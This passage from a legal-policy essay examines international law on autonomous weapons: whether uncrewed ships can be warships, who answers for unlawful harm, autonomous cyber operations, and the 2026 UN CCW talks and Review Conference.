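Two years later, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie offered an answer in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* by applying the standard rules for interpreting treaties, which start with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. They found that armed forces understand "command" in several ways, and that neither context nor purpose settled which meaning applied, so they turned to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision as long as the system is fulfilling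 the commander's intent.

If an officer on shore orders an uncrewed ship to follow submarines within a set area and fire only if attacked, the ship may still be under that officer's command even though it chooses its own course and speed. This is a reasonable reading, since the captain of a crewed ship does not make every decision either. *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, published by the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, cites a similar view based on American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine.

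Even if lawyers interpret "command" broadly, the ship must also have a crew, and it has none on board. People on shore might count as the crew of a remotely controlled vessel, but a fully autonomous one may have nobody who qualifies. According to The Strategist, both requirements are a problem for fully autonomous vessels, while a remotely controlled one at least arguably meets them.

The intent test also makes a ship's legal status depend on how well it performs. If a software fault makes the ship pursue fishing boats, it is no longer fulfilling its commander's intent, but it would be strange for it to stop being a warship mid-voyage. Foreign navies need to know a vessel's status when they meet it, and they cannot see what its commander intended. Lawyers were still debating the question in 2026, when *Command, Crew, and Code* argued for the sovereign immunity of autonomous warships, which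 protects them from interference by other states.

### Who answers for unlawful harm

If an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm, the state that used it may owe reparation, individuals may face criminal trial, and victims may sue for compensation. The group held a workshop on responsibility for military autonomous systems, a wider category than weapons. Sanders, Cavdarski and Liivoja wrote the workshop report, which the University of Queensland published in 2024. Most of the detailed arguments appear in members' separate articles, and these arguments do not form a single doctrine.

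State responsibility is the simplest of the three. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and Liivoja and Väljataga note that many international rules do not require proof of intent. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software. It might claim an honest mistake of fact, but Liivoja and Väljataga question how widely that defence should apply if everyone knows the technology is unpredictable. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Mako points out that state immunity often blocks victims' claims, and that the evidence they need may be classified.

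Criminal law is harder to apply because it focuses on intent and knowledge. An operator who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians is as guilty as one who shoots them with a rifle, but an operator who only took a foolish risk may not be guilty of a war crime. Liivoja and Väljataga concede that international criminal law does not deal adequately with negligence and recklessness. It may also be hard to identify the culprit when many people have influenced what the system does.

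Before the group existed, McFarland and Tim McCormack wrote *Mind the Gap*, an article on the related question of whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* (2015) cites the article for one difficulty, which is that a war crime has to take place in connection with an armed conflict, but developers often work in peacetime.

Military law also holds commanders liable if they fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, and it is unclear whether a machine can be a subordinate. Liivoja and Väljataga call the idea controversial but think it has some potential if lawyers adapt the doctrine. Mako writes that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later calls it a key means of accountability because a commander who deploys a weapon with known defects could be liable.

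A soldier may also claim to have been following orders. Under Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, obedience to an unlawful order is a defence only if the soldier did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the order was unlawful. Walker-Munro applies this rule to orders involving autonomous systems in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a 2023 article with a policy brief. Suppose a system wrongly labels a clinic as an enemy headquarters and an officer orders an attack on it. If the order is unlawful, the soldier's defence depends on whether there was any reason to doubt the order.

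Walker-Munro thinks that autonomous systems are unlikely to change the duty to disobey much, but that soldiers will have to learn how the systems interpret information. Commanders will need procedures for questioning a system's data and checking it against, for instance, satellite images. This is good advice, but the defence still becomes easier the less a soldier can find out about a system. Buying a poorly understood system could therefore make it harder to convict the people who use it.

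The article is less convincing on trust. Walker-Munro compares trust in a military system to an airline passenger's trust in the autopilot, which is based on the autopilot's record, but also warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. The warning fits war better than the comparison does, because an enemy is trying to deceive the system. McFarland wrote a separate article in 2022 on reconciling trust in these systems with control over them.

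Civil liability provides compensation for harm. In 2022, Walker-Munro argued for it in an article on whether the Australian military owes a duty of care, and explored strict liability for manufacturers in another. A duty of care allows an injured person to sue for negligence, but they must prove that someone was careless, which is difficult if the error arose inside complicated software. Strict liability removes that requirement, so a manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to prevent the error.

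Victims of war would find it hard to sue either the armed forces or a manufacturer. In *Shaw Savill* (1940), the High Court of Australia accepted that the armed forces owe no duty of care during actual operations against an enemy. A claim against a manufacturer might avoid that rule, but a foreign claimant would still need to find a court willing to hear the case and obtain technical evidence that the government may want to keep secret. Civil liability is therefore likely to work best for accidents in training or in peacetime.

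### Whether there is an accountability gap

Critics argue that even together, these rules can leave nobody responsible for a death. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, supports this argument in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* with an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone flew without any link to a person and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

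Castellanos-Jankiewicz also criticises the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, according to the date in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report covers human control before and during an attack, but once jamming cuts a drone's radio link, only decisions made before launch can matter. It also does not make technology companies responsible. He wants a treaty that creates enforceable duties for states and makes the companies that build these weapons liable.

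The Zaporizhzhia case involves more human responsibility than he suggests, because people chose the petrol station as the target. If the fuel tanks were civilian property and the operators knew it, the attack may have been a war crime regardless of how the drone steered. If the tanks supplied the Russian army's opponents and were a lawful target, the operators still had to take precautions and consider the people nearby. In either case, Russia would be responsible for any violation by its forces.

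But he is right about criminal liability for unintended deaths, and Liivoja and Väljataga largely agree. The difficulty predates AI, since a careless artillery crew can also be hard to convict of a war crime. Autonomous weapons could make it much more common, because more of the deaths they cause may result from errors. It therefore makes sense to call the problem a gap in criminal law, and weak enforcement elsewhere.

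The two sides disagree more about the remedy. Liivoja and Väljataga doubt that the law on autonomous cyber operations needs a complete change of approach and would rather clarify how existing rules apply. Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Valentin Jeutner of Lund University that autonomous weapons are already comprehensively regulated.

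Other members' work is closer to what Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants. Walker-Munro was exploring company liability four years earlier. Massingham and Dale Stephens looked for lessons on accountability in the law of outer space, among other places. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would compensate victims without a dispute about what the operator intended, but states that expect to use such weapons would have an obvious reason to refuse it.

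### When the system is software

Lawyers who work on autonomous weapons have mostly studied physical weapons, and those who work on cyber operations have paid little attention to autonomy. Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Väljataga tried to connect the two subjects in a 2019 study for NATO's cyber defence centre, which also published the 2021 book. They call a system autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. This is much broader than the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the system need not attack anything or use AI. A program may be autonomous in one function, such as finding vulnerable computers, and depend entirely on people for another.

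McFarland wrote the book's chapter on the concept of autonomy. He argues that much of the analysis is the same for robots and software, because a robot's control system is software that acts only through the robot's hardware.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 after infiltrating an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but then manipulated data without further instructions from its makers. Liivoja and Väljataga suggest that it was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, if software counts as a weapon.

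They do not think offensive programs like this are necessarily the hardest for lawyers to assess. States usually build them for one operation, so a legal adviser can study the target and the expected effects in detail. Stuxnet partly supports this view. It spread to computers far from Iran but did little damage there because its makers had designed it to act on specific equipment.

Liivoja and Väljataga are more concerned about defensive software that strikes back inside an enemy's network. Such a program might detect an attack on a power grid, trace it to a server in another country and shut the server down. But the server may also run a hospital's records, or the attackers may have hijacked it from an innocent owner. Unlike a missile defence system, which rarely has to determine whether there is a war, the program would have to respond lawfully in both wartime and peacetime, when different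 rules apply, and might have to do so within seconds.

If the program interferes with the server in a way that violates the other country's sovereignty, the state that deployed it is responsible even if the violation was accidental. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs, however, may require intent, and the 2019 study raised the harder question of how to prove a state's intent when its software chose what to do.

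Liivoja and Väljataga, relying on a chapter by the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, write that the duty to take precautions in war arguably does not require constant human judgement. Precautions instead fall to the developers and commanders who can influence the software before anyone uses it. This is hard to reconcile with McFarland's emphasis on being able to intervene when circumstances change, especially when software acts in milliseconds. Nobody can intervene in time unless the program pauses for approval, so the people responsible must either accept the risk beforehand or give up some of the speed that made the program attractive.

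McKenzie and Massingham's 2021 article deals with precautions against military operations, which IHL also requires of the side under attack. That side must do what it feasibly can to protect its own civilians, for example by keeping military targets away from them. For computer networks, this might mean not running military communications through the systems that a hospital depends on. This is demanding because armed forces use a great deal of civilian infrastructure, but a defender can plan for it years before an attack.

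The strongest objection to relying on existing law in this area concerns secrecy. Liivoja and Väljataga acknowledge that covert autonomous software is particularly likely to escape oversight by parliaments and courts, a problem that Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia examines in the book. It is also hard to prove which state carried out a cyber operation. They reply, correctly, that this is equally true of cyber operations without autonomy, but that does not help the victims. State responsibility is the most convincing answer to the accountability gap for drones and missiles, but it is much weaker if nobody can prove whose software did the damage.

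## The UN talks and work with militaries and the Red Cross

The main dispute in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is also whether existing law is enough. States hold these talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose rules are mostly in five protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can add a protocol without rewriting the rest, so the treaty is a natural place to discuss autonomous weapons. But its parties decide by consensus, and in November 2026 this prevented a majority of them from opening treaty negotiations.

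### How the talks work

The parties meet every year and decide what the GGE will discuss and for how long. For 2026 they gave it ten days, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists as one week in March and another from 31 August to 4 September. The GGE consists mainly of government delegations rather than independent experts. It cannot adopt a treaty. Its last mandate was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" for the parties to consider at their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years.

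The GGE is open to international organisations, NGOs and states outside the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting that the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held for these observers in January 2026. Observers can comment on a draft but cannot block it. SIPRI notes that some states have tried to make it harder for civil society groups to take part, for example by excluding them from certain sessions. Scholars can also join a government's delegation. Liivoja has attended in both academic and governmental delegations, according to his biography in Articles of War, which does not name the government.

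Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party objects, so one state can block a proposal without allies or much of an argument. The rule also affects drafts, because negotiators remove whatever they expect a powerful state to refuse. One argument for the rule is that a treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve little without the states that build them. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

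Supporters of a treaty also use the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Kmentt (2026), Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that Austria and ten other countries introduced the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023. Kmentt argues that the Assembly lets countries that have not joined the CCW take part. They can also raise subjects that the GGE mostly leaves out, such as human rights law and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, and Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) counts 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations.

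### What the group and its members contributed

The group contributed a study of what governments had told the GGE about legal review. Rosie Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja published two versions in 2023, both of which the University of Queensland lists under the group's name. They read every written submission that states made between 2013 and 2023, and some from other participants, including the ICRC and the European Union.

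Sanders and Cavdarski wrote in Articles of War that they had sorted the material into six themes: the nature of the duty to carry out reviews, the standards for reviewing autonomous weapons, the relationship between reviews and other regulation, openness, the modifications that require another review, and the independence of reviewers. They found that states' practices differed clearly and that their positions had hardly developed in ten years.

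Liivoja was more positive in his own post for Articles of War, describing legal review as an area of growing agreement. In 2019 the parties endorsed a principle that largely repeated Article 36 and did not mention autonomous weapons. By 2023 the GGE had agreed on wording specifically about them, calling on reviewers to consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use and the types of target it might attack.

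Both accounts can be right, because a government may keep repeating its own position while its diplomats accept more detailed common wording. But the study covered only what states were willing to put in writing. A state with no review procedure had little reason to submit a paper about reviews, so the submissions probably overrepresent the few countries that take reviews seriously. The study was still useful because it supplied the starting points for the first expert meeting in Sydney.

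There is little sign that the group took part in the GGE under its own name. UNODA's page for the 2026 sessions lists no working paper or side event by the group or by APILS. The nearest link is a SIPRI briefing on military procurement that Goussac, Liivoja's frequent co-author, gave in March 2026.

Liivoja spoke at a CCW side event on 2 September 2025, in a week when the GGE was meeting. He introduced a guide to the whole convention that he had written with Sanders and Penny Saultry. According to UNODA's *Launch of the CCW Implementation Guide* (2025), the European Union helped pay for the guide, which gives officials practical advice on applying the treaty in their own legal systems. For instance, a state that accepts a ban on a weapon may have to change its criminal law and military manuals. The programme listed Liivoja as a director of APILS, but the guide is a UN publication, not the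 institute's or the group's.

His commentary on the 2026 talks is personal work. The University of Queensland lists "Crunch time for the discussion about autonomous weapons", which the international law blog Opinio Juris published on 27 August, four days before the GGE's final session. On 5 October the blog published his "Words (don't come easy)", about how the GGE characterises autonomous weapons. The same day, he and four co-authors, including Goussac and Jessica Dorsey, introduced a symposium on the talks under the title "The end of the beginning".

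### The GGE's report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without its operator intervening. This is narrower than the usual definition in one respect, because it excludes a weapon that selects and attacks targets but only destroys empty vehicles.

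Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, argues in EJIL: Talk! that the wording is very broad in other respects. An earlier draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and a third machine may attack it. A different set of machines may carry out the next attack, so it may be impossible to say in advance which ones belong to the weapon system. The word "capable" widens the definition further, since it could cover equipment that merely might contribute to an attack.

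States might then have to conduct an Article 36 review of equipment that is not a weapon. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders already favour reviewing some equipment that does no harm itself, so they might welcome part of this result. But reviewers cannot test every possible combination of sensors and launchers, and the definition sets no obvious limit on which ones they must test.

Sari does not think the definition's breadth is necessarily a flaw, but expects the open questions to return in any negotiations. The ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. A broad definition leaves fewer loopholes but makes it harder for a state to know what it is agreeing to restrict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report as a whole understated states'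 progress but was good enough to start negotiations.

### The Review Conference

Before the Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened, though a partisan one, since Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty.

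Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft contained alternatives for its most important words, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". The majority made repeated concessions on Friday. At about 2 am on Saturday, 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 am the text contained neither. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

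The change of verb probably matters less than the vague noun "instrument". In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, a project that Russia itself had promoted, and the committee produced a treaty, but its mandate had specified a convention. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, and any party can still prevent the CCW from choosing a treaty.

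ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the decision to continue talks a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", which is the more accurate description for anyone who wanted binding rules. It is still a small advance, because the GGE's previous mandate was to work on elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself.

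States that want a treaty could try another route within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that Article 8 of the convention allows a state to propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text.

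Two defections would be enough to lose that majority, and a government may like a text without wanting a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. The 65 votes would also only convene the conference, and its members would still have to decide how to adopt a protocol.

### What a treaty should contain

Stop Killer Robots wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and worries that the GGE's focus on compliance with existing law has drawn attention away from the broader importance of human control. In its August working paper, the ICRC likewise recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting others to targets that are "military objectives by nature".

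IHL allows attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and on ordinary objects that have become military targets because of how someone uses them, such as a house with a sniper inside. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack the tank but not the house. This would make the software's task much easier, because the software would have to recognise military equipment but not work out what people were doing in a building. The proposal would also have ruled out the drone attack on propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if they were supplying an army. It would not remove the danger to civilians near a battle tank, so states would need other limits too.

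Natalia Jevglevskaja and Liivoja wrote about humanitarian arguments for arms control in a 2021 book chapter, which the University of Queensland lists among the group's papers. Such arguments can lead to different rules. Someone who fears that software will mistake civilians for soldiers might be satisfied with better sensors or a restriction on targets. But those who think it degrading for a machine to select a person for death will want a ban on targeting people, however good the sensors are. Supporters of autonomy also have a humanitarian argument, since an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier.

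In 2024, Liivoja saw legal reviews and new rules as compatible, which set him apart from both the campaigners and the states that think existing law is adequate. In Articles of War, he was also fairly hopeful about the talks. He repeated a former Chair's comparison of the participating states to ships in a convoy, travelling in roughly the same direction without having agreed on a destination. After the Review Conference, the comparison seems to overstate how far Russia shared that direction.

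In the same post, Liivoja wrote that the ICRC's advocacy of new rules seemed to have overshadowed its role as guardian of existing ones. This criticism is a little unfair. The ICRC published a guide to legal reviews in 2006, when governments had little else to use, and Liivoja acknowledges that the ICRC has repeatedly stressed the importance of reviews in the GGE. If reviews and new rules are compatible, as he argues, the ICRC can promote both.

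Australia has mostly worked on proposals with its allies. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes "Principles and Good Practices" that Australia proposed with Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In 2024 Australia submitted a working paper about its expert meetings on legal review, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. UNODA lists two more joint papers from 2025, one with the United States. The Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) welcomed the GGE's progress that May on behalf of 21 countries.

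In 2017 Australia told the talks that a sweeping ban was premature, but it now takes an active part in drafting. It also co-hosted the April 2026 regional security meeting at which Kmentt argued for negotiations. New Zealand was among the seven states that formally proposed negotiations in November, but Australia was not. Australia's public position is best described as support for the GGE's work without a leading role in the push for a treaty.

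Liivoja and the Australian government have similar views on legal reviews, unsurprisingly after three expert meetings together. He has also been a visiting legal fellow at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. But neither fact shows that he shares the government's position on a treaty.

### Work with militaries, governments and the Red Cross

In 2024 the group held a workshop on assurance for military systems that use AI. The university published the workshop report, written by Sanders, Sam Hartridge and Liivoja. Assurance matters to lawyers because a legal review depends on evidence about how a system behaves. Engineers might show that a targeting program meets its specification, but that is of limited use if the specification omits soldiers who are trying to surrender. Lawyers therefore need to be involved when engineers decide what to test.

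APILS runs the podcast it took over from the group and an online information portal on the legal review of weapons. Liivoja is the portal's general editor. He has also been a visiting lecturer at the Estonian Military Academy, independently of the group.

Members have also advised Australian officials and politicians, usually through written submissions. In 2020, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie were among 13 people who wrote a university submission on the foreign ministry's cyber and technology strategy. In 2024, Sanders, Liivoja, Walker-Munro and three others wrote another university submission, to a parliamentary inquiry into the Defence Department's annual report. The same year, APILS published a submission by Liivoja, Sanders and Jevglevskaja on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Australia's revised guide to legal review is much better evidence of influence, because the submissions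 show only that members offered advice, not that anyone followed it.

Liivoja has also done advisory work as an individual expert. In 2025 he wrote a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain about how principles for responsible military AI relate to international law. REAIM, a similarly named series of international summits on the same subject, welcomes a wide range of participants but has no authority to make law, according to SIPRI. Liivoja also helped write a 2024 framework on human decision-making for the standards association of the engineering body IEEE. Engineers and armed forces can use such documents without Russia's agreement, but they don't have to follow them.

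The group has links to two separate Red Cross organisations. ICRC staff took part in the expert meetings on legal review, and Liivoja is deputy chair of the Queensland council of the Australian Red Cross, a national society. He does not speak for the ICRC in that role, and he has criticised the ICRC's work in the GGE.
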